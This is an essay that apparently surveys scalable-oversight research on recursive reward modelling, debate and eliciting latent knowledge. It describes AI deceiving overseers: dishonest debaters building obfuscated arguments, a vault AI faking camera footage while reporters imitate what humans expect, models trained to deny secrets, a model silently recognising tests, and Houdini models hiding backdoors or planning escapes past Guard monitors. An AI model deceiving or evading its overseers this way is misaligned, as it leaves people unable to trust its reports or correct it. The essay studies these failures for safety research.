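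Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they could tell, they could build long arguments with hard-to-find flaws for every physics question they were studying. They report no success rates and hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. A rule against long, fragile arguments could also exclude honest ones, which looked much the same. Two of the honest arguments already had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument worked out. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

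Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a fast test, which shows that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, and gives a short proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X, and none above it. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater has no known practical way to always tell which. Such a method would find the smaller factor, which lies below the square root of RSA-2048, by halving the range about a thousand times, and nobody knows how to find that factor in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that some step must be wrong but nobody can say which.

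Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work. The honest debater could explain that checking a short proof is far easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it has none. They worry about arguments where the honest side can't make that case to the judge. For example, an expert may feel that an approach to a physics problem is going wrong because it resembles many others that went wrong, and a lay judge can't check that feeling.

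Checking steps at random doesn't help much when a single flaw can ruin a long argument. If one of 10,000 steps is fatally flawed, a person who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 5,000 to have an even chance. If all 100 steps pass, a judge who began with a 50% belief that the argument was flawless should raise it only to 50.3%. Random checking works much better if the conclusion can survive some mistakes. If the argument fails only when at least 1,000 of the 10,000 steps are wrong, then 100 random checks have a more than 99.99% chance of finding a wrong step in an argument that fails.

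Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only arguments like the second kind, or ones small enough to search. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the class of problems the judge can decide shrinks from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is clever but untrustworthy, writes out a proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices and accepting a small chance of error. So a debater has to be able to write out the whole argument, which may still be too long for a person to read but has to be small compared with the computation that went into training the AI. The researchers noted that if the debaters have enough computation to write everything out, one could skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate a human checker verify the proof.

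### Refusing what nobody can check

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike treats obfuscated arguments as another case where judging an answer is harder than producing one, and he agrees that RRM won't work well on such tasks. He also objects that Barnes and Christiano described the problem for debate, and at most for a form of iterated amplification that depends less than RRM does on judging being easy.

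The objection does seem to carry over to RRM, though. According to a discussion under the *Debate update* post, the problem for iterated amplification is that a breakdown can include questions the model doesn't know how to answer. A person can't always tell a bad breakdown that gives a wrong answer from a good one that gives a right answer without unpacking the whole tree. An RRM assistant can break down an evaluation in the same way and pass confident guesses up to the user.

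Leike's main answer is his rule of rejecting work that comes without evidence. He thinks RRM could easily supervise the primality example, because people can understand why the fast test works and accept its result. The user would have to reject the agent's answer only if the agent could support it with nothing but an intuition about the number.

An obfuscated argument is harder to reject, because it comes with thousands of steps of plausible evidence. The user needs a stricter rule, such as rejecting any long argument that a single bad step would invalidate, unless someone can show that they would have found the bad step. The user could apply this rule by looking at the argument's length and structure, without judging the individual steps. But the rule would also reject sound arguments with the same structure.

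Refusal therefore solves the problem only for users who stick to the strict rule, and they give up any true and useful conclusions that have only long, fragile arguments behind them. This loss is part of the alignment tax, and its size depends on how common such conclusions are. A user who accepts whatever looks well supported still has the original problem. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions depend on such arguments, while Leike says it is unclear how much the issue matters in practice, but none of them has measured it.

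### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol that gets around obfuscation by having the first AI record every step as it carries out the task. The second AI then points to one step that it says is wrong. A person judges that step, and the first AI wins if the step is right.

The theory models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. If the task takes T steps, the honest AI needs only slightly more than T steps (on the order of T log T), even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The person answers a fixed number of questions, however large T is. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the honest AI and the judge need to do only limited work.

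Obfuscation fails here because a person could judge each step and the honest AI is able to go through them all. A dishonest AI can't just assert that RSA-2048 has no factor below X. It would have to write out the divisions, and there are far too many.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers also proved a version for uncertain judgements. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The first AI leaves out one study, predicting a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in its methods. The second AI disputes that prediction. Human raters look at the study, and the first AI wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

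This version works only if the final answer isn't too sensitive to individual judgements. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K times that amount. The number of human answers needed grows with K², but not with the length of the task. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, although constants in proofs are often far larger than anyone would need in practice.

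The most important assumption is that an argument of polynomial length exists in which a person could judge every step, and that the AI can produce it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this assumption may fail. An AI may reach an answer quickly using shortcuts it learned in training, while the version a person could follow might be about as long as all the training data. Even an argument of polynomial length can be too long to check. If the length of the human version is the square of the AI's, an argument that takes the AI a million steps has a trillion steps in the human version.

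The natural remedy is to write out a short version of the first AI's argument and expand only the step in dispute. But this allows obfuscation again, because the first AI can fill the short version with claimed answers to questions that neither AI can answer.

The same post considers letting the second AI set a test. In the factoring case, the second AI could choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of the first AI about the factors of the result. If the copy can't answer, the first AI's claim to know about the factors of RSA-2048 looks like a bluff. The test works only when someone can make up a realistic question together with its secret answer. The post gives a counterexample from cryptography in which making such a pair is too hard, so the test can't be a general solution.

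### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first published in 2025, no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. It gives the two debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
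4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer.

Alice earns more the larger Bob's error, but only if she was right about its direction. In each round before the last, his error is measured by comparing his earlier estimate with his new estimates for the parts. In the last round, his earlier estimate is compared with the human answer.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 points. If she hides a flaw among ten again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gets almost no reward, and Bob's estimates already imply that her conclusion is false.

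Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice answers dishonestly in this game, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers can stop her from gaining by it, on average over many questions. They also prove that if she answers honestly, she can win against any Bob, provided she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts produce only small doubts about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If the claim instead depends on 10,000 steps all being right, ρ is 10,000.

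If Alice is honest but has only an unstable argument, she loses, because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from a false one and rejects both. Rejecting both makes the protocol less useful, but doesn't cause it to accept a false claim.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the method for constructing him uses the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find him some other way. Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol on trained language models in *When Debate Fails*. Bob's workload also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, and going from two to ten multiplies the bound on it by more than 80 million. The main theorem in the first version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the mistake, and the team published a corrected version in July 2026.

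Critics argued that the 2025 protocol should not change minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could already avoid accepting false answers by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting honest arguments that are long and fragile, and the new protocol rejects those too. But it wasn't obvious beforehand that an honest opponent could hold off a liar without vastly more computing power. The theorem gives a reason to think that obfuscation can make people reject true answers but needn't make them accept false ones. That matters for safety, but the critics have the stronger argument on how far judgement can reach.

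Debate could still work in practice if obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most questions, or if honest debaters can usually find a stable argument when they look for one. In the physics debates, the honest debaters might have done better by relying on several independent lines of evidence.

### The price of a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) determines how much work it takes to check unstable arguments. In its simpler protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, the debate continues on a subclaim he picks at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so he never has to know which subclaim is false.

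Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support some claim, when in fact no more than half do. She must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a paper picked at random from those she counts as support has at least a one in four chance of being misreported. If she says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him reject that argument as too sensitive.

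With several layers, these chances multiply. If ρ is 4 at each of three layers, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and about 290 runs have a 99% chance. With 99 subclaims at each layer, checking every branch would mean checking 970,299 branches. Unlike the 2025 protocol's guarantee, this one's guarantee applies to each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

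Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Finding a flaw in an argument with d layers takes on the order of ρ^d queries. Splitting the 10,000-step argument into pairs therefore doesn't avoid a long search. Each pair has a ρ of 2, but reaching single steps takes about 14 layers, and 2^14 is more than 10,000. The bound counts the opponent's searching as well as the human's, so it's consistent with the 2023 protocol, where a person can check a single step because an AI has already gone through all the others.

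A better protocol would have to use knowledge of how human judgement works, as well as the answers people give. Mathematicians have done this for ordinary computer programs, whose code they can inspect, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same for people.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computers to check formal proofs of claims where every step has to hold, and using debate for claims that rest on many imperfect pieces of evidence. Some of the judgements people would most want from RRM don't fit cleanly into either group. For example, checking that a program hides nothing malicious means checking every part of it, but deciding what counts as malicious can take human judgement that nobody knows how to write into a formal proof.

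## What if the AI knows things it cannot explain?

Debate and RRM both need someone to put the case for an answer into words. An AI may get the answer right without being able to do that. Latent knowledge is what a model has learned and uses but does not report. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argued that latent knowledge could make RRM fail even if everything else about the method worked.

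### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault is full of sensors and machinery that nobody knows how to operate well, so the owners train an AI to do it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict those ratings, and the system searches for the actions with the best predicted rating.

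Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a burglar, while another might let the burglar leave with the diamond as the camera keeps showing a picture of it. Both videos look the same, so people rate them the same. But the predictor must somehow include the tampering in its calculations, or it could not have predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft.

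The owners could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but may stop working against a sophisticated enough system, so they would rather ask the AI what happened. To do this, the owners add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

Training the reporter requires questions with known answers, so the owners use simple situations in which people are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would answer all of these questions correctly. The direct translator reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. The human simulator infers what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

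| What happens | What a person concludes from the video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the burglar | The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| The burglar takes the diamond in plain view | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| The burglar takes the diamond and fakes the video perfectly | The diamond is safe | No | Yes |

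Only the last case distinguishes the two reporters, and people can't label it correctly. If they label it anyway, they will say the diamond is safe, and training will favour the human simulator. Any other labelling mistake has the same effect.

The owners also can't easily find out afterwards which reporter they have. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in safety research, where developers might train a model on questions they can check and hope that it also does well on the ones they can't. Nobody can directly measure whether it does without a way to evaluate its answers to those harder questions.

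### What honest assistants add

One way to get better labels is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera software, and the operator exploits one of them. Observers may check a few others and see nothing wrong, but the operator knows what happened. These labels penalise a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that copies an observer who thinks of everything a person could think of. That reporter will still miss an attack that uses physics nobody knows.

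RRM could help here, because AI assistants could teach the operator the new physics, and the operator could then stage and label more advanced attacks. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that RRM, debate and amplification might fail to produce assistants anyone can trust. For the sake of argument, they assume success, with assistants that do research and describe the results as honestly as their abilities and time allow. Christiano had studied the obstacles to debate and amplification, and thought the most severe ones remained even in this optimistic case.

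The obstacle comes from how the predictor learns. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, makes a huge number of small adjustments to the network, keeping whatever improves its predictions. None of these adjustments has to make sense to anyone. An assisted human learns by considering arguments, running experiments and following explanations, which Christiano and colleagues loosely call "doing science". They see no particular reason why the two processes should need the same amount of computing to acquire the same knowledge. Either one may need less, depending on what is being learned. When gradient descent needs less, the predictor may have learned something that the assistants can't work out and explain with the computing available.

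They illustrate this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A more powerful successor might cost far less to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks to make predictions, and people know little about those networks except that the predictions are good.

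This argument is about cost. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computing than training the same AI without safeguards, because a much more expensive method would give people a reason not to use it. Suppose training the predictor costs $100 million and the owners can spend another $10 million on assistants. If explaining everything the predictor has learned would cost $1 billion, most of it will go unexplained, and the AI may find a plan that depends on the unexplained part. With a large enough budget, the assistants might explain it all.

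The argument doesn't prove that RRM must fail. Christiano and colleagues call it plausible that explanation takes much more effort than prediction, and they accept that someone might refute this by showing that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They also look for the worst case, and reject a method if they can describe any possible situation in which it fails. This is a good way to test a claim that RRM will scale without limit, since one exception refutes it, but it doesn't show how often the exception would occur.

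Christiano thinks assistance makes a large difference. When a reader asked why it should help, he replied that it makes the human simulator's task much harder and greatly narrows the range of cases in which the simulator fails to report tampering. Each assistant is as capable as the AI, so the reporter doesn't have enough computing power to simulate a person with a team of them and can only approximate what they would conclude. Christiano often imagines giving the assistants 10 to 100 times as much computing time, which would be practical because the reporter probably needs far fewer training examples than the predictor.

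This might even make honesty easier, because a reporter with little computing time might do better by looking up what the predictor already knows than by working out what an assisted human would conclude. Christiano guessed that this would not be enough by itself.

### Concepts that don't match ours

If gradient descent learns so efficiently, people could try using it to improve their own understanding. Christiano and colleagues consider a speculative method called imitative generalization, which would search for the changes to the operator's picture of the world that most improve the operator's predictions. The operator would then label videos using the improved picture.

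In the worst case, the improved picture of the world does not include the concept of a diamond. People think about the vault in terms of diamonds, burglars and cameras, but the model that predicts best may use entirely different concepts. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things that a description of the world refers to. The operator would then predict the video very well but might be unable to report whether the diamond was in the room.

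Some mismatches look manageable. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, a translator can search those points for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy models whose workings contain nothing a person would recognise as a concept.

Even then, people might be able to find the right translation. Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our own world. Discovering the code's rules through science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but people who had the code and could see the world it produces might match the two in a few years. The right match could be obvious once someone found it. But people lack a general procedure for recognising it, which they would need to train a reporter.

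### Can training favour the honest reporter?

When two reporters do equally well in training, developers might be able to influence which one it produces by penalising complicated reporters. This could favour a direct translator, which only has to find information in the predictor, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the direct translator may have to grow as the predictor does, while the size of the human simulator depends only on people. If so, the penalty would favour the human simulator once the predictor was large enough.

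Christiano and colleagues found similar counterexamples to their other ideas, though they thought some were promising. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and gave prizes to 32, according to its *ELK prize results*, which also describes counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One family rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or the theft is perfectly hidden. A dishonest reporter could still earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose a different believable story each time.

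*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) puts the problem into mathematical form, describing the world as a network of causes and effects, some of which the evaluator can't observe. An agent is honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. An evaluation simulator, which corresponds to the human simulator, gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable.

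They prove two results about agents that do as well as possible in training:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and an agent can learn their pattern, every such agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, unless the training method prefers some of the successful agents to others.

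The title sounds stronger than the results. The second theorem shows that training may go wrong, but not how likely that is, and it doesn't apply to methods that favour honest agents for some reason other than their answers. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so their results don't cover ontology mismatch.

The theorem applies only if the evaluator, which in RRM is the assisted human, would judge wrongly in some conditions. This is the point in dispute, because someone who thinks RRM can scale without limit would say that good enough assistants prevent such errors. The theorem therefore describes a danger that follows if RRM has a limit, but gives no reason to expect one. That reason still has to come from the claim that gradient descent can learn things more easily than anyone can explain them.

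### A drug without an explanation

In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike restates the argument with a medical example. A model predicts biological processes in detail but is bad at explaining them. It designs a new drug by predicting its effects on the body, but can't explain how or why the drug works. Assistants of similar ability can't explain it either, so a human using them can't tell whether the drug is safe without testing it on people. Even a trial would miss side effects that develop very slowly. Leike agrees that RRM would not work well here unless there were enough safety margin to learn from what happened to patients.

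He again replies that the user should reject work that comes without evidence. This rule works whether the model has a correct intuition or is trying to get something harmful past the user, so the user doesn't have to know which. But it also means patients lose a drug that might have been good.

This rule suits the drug better than the diamond, because anyone can see that the drug comes without an explanation. The plan for protecting the diamond comes with what looks like excellent evidence, a video of the diamond in its place. To be safe, the owners would have to reject every plan they can't understand, however good its predicted result. Christiano and colleagues accept that people could avoid the danger this way, but they fear that AI which uses incomprehensible plans may be so effective that someone will build it anyway.

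Leike also asks how common such cases are. He proposes estimating this by comparing the flaws a model can detect in its own work with those it points out when asked. When he wrote the essay, he had no clean example of the problem in existing models and expected the hardest obstacles to alignment to lie elsewhere.

### Do models know more than they report?

Researchers have since found clearer cases of unreported knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, then measured how well the model could rank right answers above wrong ones, first using its output probabilities and then using a simple classifier trained on its internal activity.

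The classifier ranked the answers better for all three models, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that models can hold knowledge they don't report, but an author's name needs no explanation, unlike the knowledge in the drug example. Gekhman and colleagues could also train their classifier on questions they had answers to, while the vault's owners have no such answers for well-hidden thefts.

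*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer, because it includes a task, guessing the gender of a blog's author from the text, at which models are far better than people. Prompting the models with human labels failed to bring out their full ability. The paper's method, which uses no human labels, did better. It searches for a set of answers that are consistent and that the model can predict from one another.

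That method finds whatever distinction stands out most to the model, which may not be the one the user wants. The researchers showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because the model could not have known about this preference.

The distinction that stands out may not be between true and false either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama models pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. In one version, the prompt also said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. They tested methods that use no labels and a method trained only on easy questions with known answers, which is how the vault's owners first tried to train their reporter.

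The most noticeable of these distractions lowered accuracy. On a set of public statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. No method did well reliably across all the tests, and combining methods helped only partly. A method that follows a character's opinion is a crude version of the human simulator. The experiment is much easier than the diamond case, because the prompt stated the character's opinion and the researchers had the right answers to compare against.

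Models can also know things that they could easily put into words but don't. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. For example, a model would write replies suited to a female user but deny knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secret was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic used it to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model had recognised some situations as tests without saying so.

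In all these cases, a person would understand the hidden knowledge once it was revealed. The studies make it more plausible that an AI could leave out something important, and they weaken Leike's early impression that the problem is hard to find in real models. But the argument about RRM depends on whether honest assistants would need far more computing to explain what a model knows than the model needed to learn it, and none of the studies tested that.

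### The price of insisting on explanations

Some evidence suggests that training a model to give answers others can check makes it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) starts from an earlier experiment in which Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write maths solutions that a weaker model could check. The trained model got 60% of grade-school problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this difference a legibility tax.

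Kim and Lee nearly removed this tax by splitting the work between two models. One learned to solve the problems, and the other learned to rewrite each solution, without changing the answer, in a form that a smaller model could check. The solver got 57.0% of problems right, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct. A single model trained in roughly the earlier way got 22.3%.

This is encouraging for RRM where a simple explanation exists, as it does for every grade-school maths problem. The drug example covers cases where there isn't one, or where finding it would take too much effort. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

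In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike discusses how large an alignment tax developers could accept. The tax can be worse performance, extra development cost or delay. He measures worse performance by how much extra computing a safer model needs, when it is running, to match a less safe one, so a model that needs twice as much has a tax of 100%. He thinks even 10% might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company.

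Rejecting unexplained work could cost much more than that. Suppose two drug companies use the same model, and it designs 30 drugs that pass their trials but can explain only 10 of them. A company that insists on explanations has 10 drugs to sell, while its competitor has 30. If some of the other 20 have side effects that take decades to appear, the competitor will have had decades of extra sales by then. The careful company may not be able to catch up by running the model for longer, because even all the computing it can afford may not produce the missing explanations.

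Christiano has said that ignoring whatever is hard to check is like running a company entirely by A/B tests, which try two versions of something and keep the one that scores better. Such a company would use up everything it couldn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. Likewise, he expects people who relied only on what they could check to lose out to AI that used everything it knew.

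Leike's reply is therefore weak where competitors are free to accept unexplained work. It would be stronger if a regulator made every company reject such work. The tax would then fall on all of them, but patients would still go without the drugs that nobody could explain.

It is also stronger for the task Leike cares about most, which is using AI to do alignment research. That AI doesn't have to compete for customers. In his example, the computing for alignment work would cost 1% of the price of developing the next AI, so a tax of 1,000% would raise it to only 11%. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold cost could be acceptable, depending on how much work is needed. But he warns that such taxes could compound from one generation of AI to the next.

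This matters for the diamond argument, which assumes that safety can add only a little to the cost of training. Developers who could spend 100 times that much on explanation could understand more of what an AI knows. How much more depends on how quickly the cost of explanation rises as models become more capable.

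## Do mistakes grow from one generation of assistants to the next?

Even an AI that can explain everything it knows will sometimes be wrong, and in RRM its mistakes affect the training of the next AI. Suppose the assistant that summarises plots tends to leave out loose ends. The user never hears about loose ends, so the novel-writing AI loses no reward for them. If that AI later helps the user judge scripts for a television series, it may not mention loose ends either, and the scriptwriting AI may learn to abandon whole storylines.

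Leike and colleagues didn't know whether mistakes would accumulate like this, but they suggested dampening them by using several agents together, known as an ensemble, and by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them.

The argument by induction works only if errors stay bounded, but assistants don't have to be perfect for that. Suppose that 1% of each agent's judgements contain a new mistake, and that it also inherits some of its predecessor's mistakes. If it inherits half of them, the total never exceeds 2%. If it inherits all of them, the total reaches 10% after ten generations. If each old mistake leads to 1.2 new ones, the total reaches 26% after ten generations and keeps growing faster. In the long run, the total depends mostly on how much of its error each generation passes on.

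### What perfect training would produce

Some errors might remain even if training worked perfectly. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* considers what RRM would approximate in that case, treating all the agents as versions of one model at different stages. The final model earns as much reward as possible from a person who consults an earlier model, which earns as much reward as possible from a person who consults a still earlier one, and so on. Drawn out in full, this is an enormous tree in which people and models alternate.

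Iterated amplification that trains by imitation has a simpler limit than RRM, a tree made up only of people consulting one another. Those people might make mistakes, but one can reason about the tree by asking what people would do. For RRM, one also has to know what every model in the tree would do, and nobody knows what even a single round of reward modelling leads to in the limit. Some of the models might deceive the people who judge them. Hubinger therefore calls it "a very open question" whether RRM's tree is aligned. He adds that if the models had different preferences about the final output, they might compete for control of it.

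This shows that better training alone wouldn't stop errors from growing, though it doesn't show that they do grow. More training makes each model better at earning reward, which helps only if the person giving the reward judges well.

### A chain of oversight games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the problem. They studied chains in which a trusted AI oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. They count RRM among the methods that share this idea, though unlike RRM, their chain has no human judge at each step.

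Each step is a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a stronger AI, called Houdini, which tries to get past it. Both have an Elo rating, the kind of score used for chess players. If G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games for every one it loses.

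These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues compared them with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers. They expected the relationship to have three parts. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game properly, so its skill stays flat. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line. Eventually the model plays as well as anyone can, and skill levels off again. The slope of the middle part is how many points of game skill a model gains for each point of general ability.

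They found all three parts in a simple counting game. Players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. Weak models often broke the rules, play improved steadily among better ones, and the best ones all played the winning strategy.

Engels and colleagues then measured skill in four games that resemble oversight. They used the fitted lines to calculate the chance that a chain would succeed if the final Houdini were 400 points more able than the first Guard. A chain succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step. They assumed the best number of equal steps for each game.

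| Game | What the players do | How skill changes with ability | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and the Guard picks one | The Guard's rises, while Houdini's stays roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers, playing as Guards, try to identify a secret killer among them | Both rise, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Houdini hides a fault in a program, and the Guard inspects the code | Houdini's rises steeply, the Guard's only slightly | 10.0% |
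| Wargames | Houdini plans an escape from a fictional AI company, and the Guard plans to stop it | The Guard's rises, while Houdini's stays roughly flat | 9.4% |

Another version of the paper gives 51.4% for debate and 9.8% for wargames. In both versions, the best of these games gives about even odds. Engels and colleagues compare this with the United States' requirement that civilian aircraft have fewer than one death per 100,000 flight hours.

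The low figure for wargames is weak evidence of how errors build up along a chain. Houdini won most of the time, but its skill hardly changed with ability, so a stronger Houdini was not much harder to stop than a weaker one.

### Why more steps help, and then stop helping

Putting invented numbers into the equations shows what a longer chain can and can't do. Suppose both slopes are 1, and the Guard would be 400 points ahead in a game against a Houdini of equal general ability. Suppose also that the final Houdini is 800 points more able than the first Guard.

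| Number of steps | Who is ahead in each game | Guard's chance in each game | Chance of winning every game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Houdini, by 400 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | Neither | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | The Guard, by 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | The Guard, by 300 points | 85% | 27% |

With four steps, for example, each Houdini is 200 points more able than its Guard. This halves the Guard's 400-point advantage, and the remaining 200-point lead gives the Guard a 76% chance of winning. The Guards have to win all four games, so the chance for the chain is 0.76^4, or 33%. With eight steps, each game is easier for the Guard, but the chance for the chain is lower because there are four more games to win.

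Splitting the gap into smaller steps helps only because the Guard has an advantage at equal ability. Without that advantage, one step would succeed about 1.0% of the time and two steps about 0.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when the Guard has no such advantage. When the slopes are 1 and the Guard's advantage is very large, the best step is about 174 points, regardless of the total gap.

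If the total gap doubles to 1,600 points, the best chain has eight steps and succeeds 11% of the time, which is 33% of 33%. At 3,200 points, the best chain succeeds about 1% of the time. The Guard faces the same odds at every step, so its chance of winning every game shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer.

A larger advantage slows the decline. If the Guard started 1,240 points ahead at equal ability, five steps would cover the 800-point gap with a 99% chance of success, and fifty steps would cover 8,000 points with a 90% chance. That chain would also fail eventually, but it might last as long as needed.

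### When a chain could go on without limit

For a chain to go on without limit, the Guard's odds have to improve as the chain gets longer. Suppose the Guard starts with an advantage of A points at equal ability, and each Houdini is s points more able than its Guard. Call the Guard's slope m_G and Houdini's slope m_H. Once the Guards have become x points more able than the first one, Houdini's lead in the game is:

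H − G = −A + m_H × s − (m_G − m_H) × x

The last term determines the long-run outcome. If the slopes are equal, the term disappears and every game has the same odds. If Houdini's slope is steeper, Houdini's lead grows until the Guard almost always loses. If the Guard's slope is steeper, its chance of losing eventually becomes small and then shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step, so the chances of losing add up to a finite total even over infinitely many games.

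For example, if the Guard's slope rises to 1.5 while the 400-point advantage and the 200-point steps stay the same, the chain succeeds 56% of the time over 800 points and 52% over 1,600. Even an endless chain succeeds about 52% of the time, because nearly all the risk is in the first few steps. If the Guard started 1,200 points ahead instead, the endless chain would succeed more than 99% of the time.

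The Guard's slope was steeper than Houdini's in Debate, Mafia and wargames. If those lines continued forever, the chance of success would fall as the gap widened but stay above zero, though possibly very close to it. In backdoor code, Houdini's slope was steeper, so the chance of success would fall to zero.

The lines can't continue forever if skill levels off, and the outcome depends on whose skill levels off first. If Houdini's skill levels off, stronger Houdinis are no harder to oversee, and one last oversight step is enough for all of them. If the Guard's skill levels off while Houdini's is still rising, the Guard eventually loses. An endless chain can therefore work only if the Guard's skill rises faster than Houdini's and doesn't level off first.

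In RRM, the Guard is the assisted human. The assistants improve with each generation, but the person who makes the final judgement does not. If that person becomes the bottleneck, the assisted human's skill levels off, which limits how far RRM can scale. The model can't predict whether or when this happens, because Engels and colleagues didn't test people.

### How well the model fits

Engels and colleagues measured only single games and multiplied the results. They tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, that spanned fewer than 400 points of general ability and are now well behind the best available. The published success rates therefore come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data.

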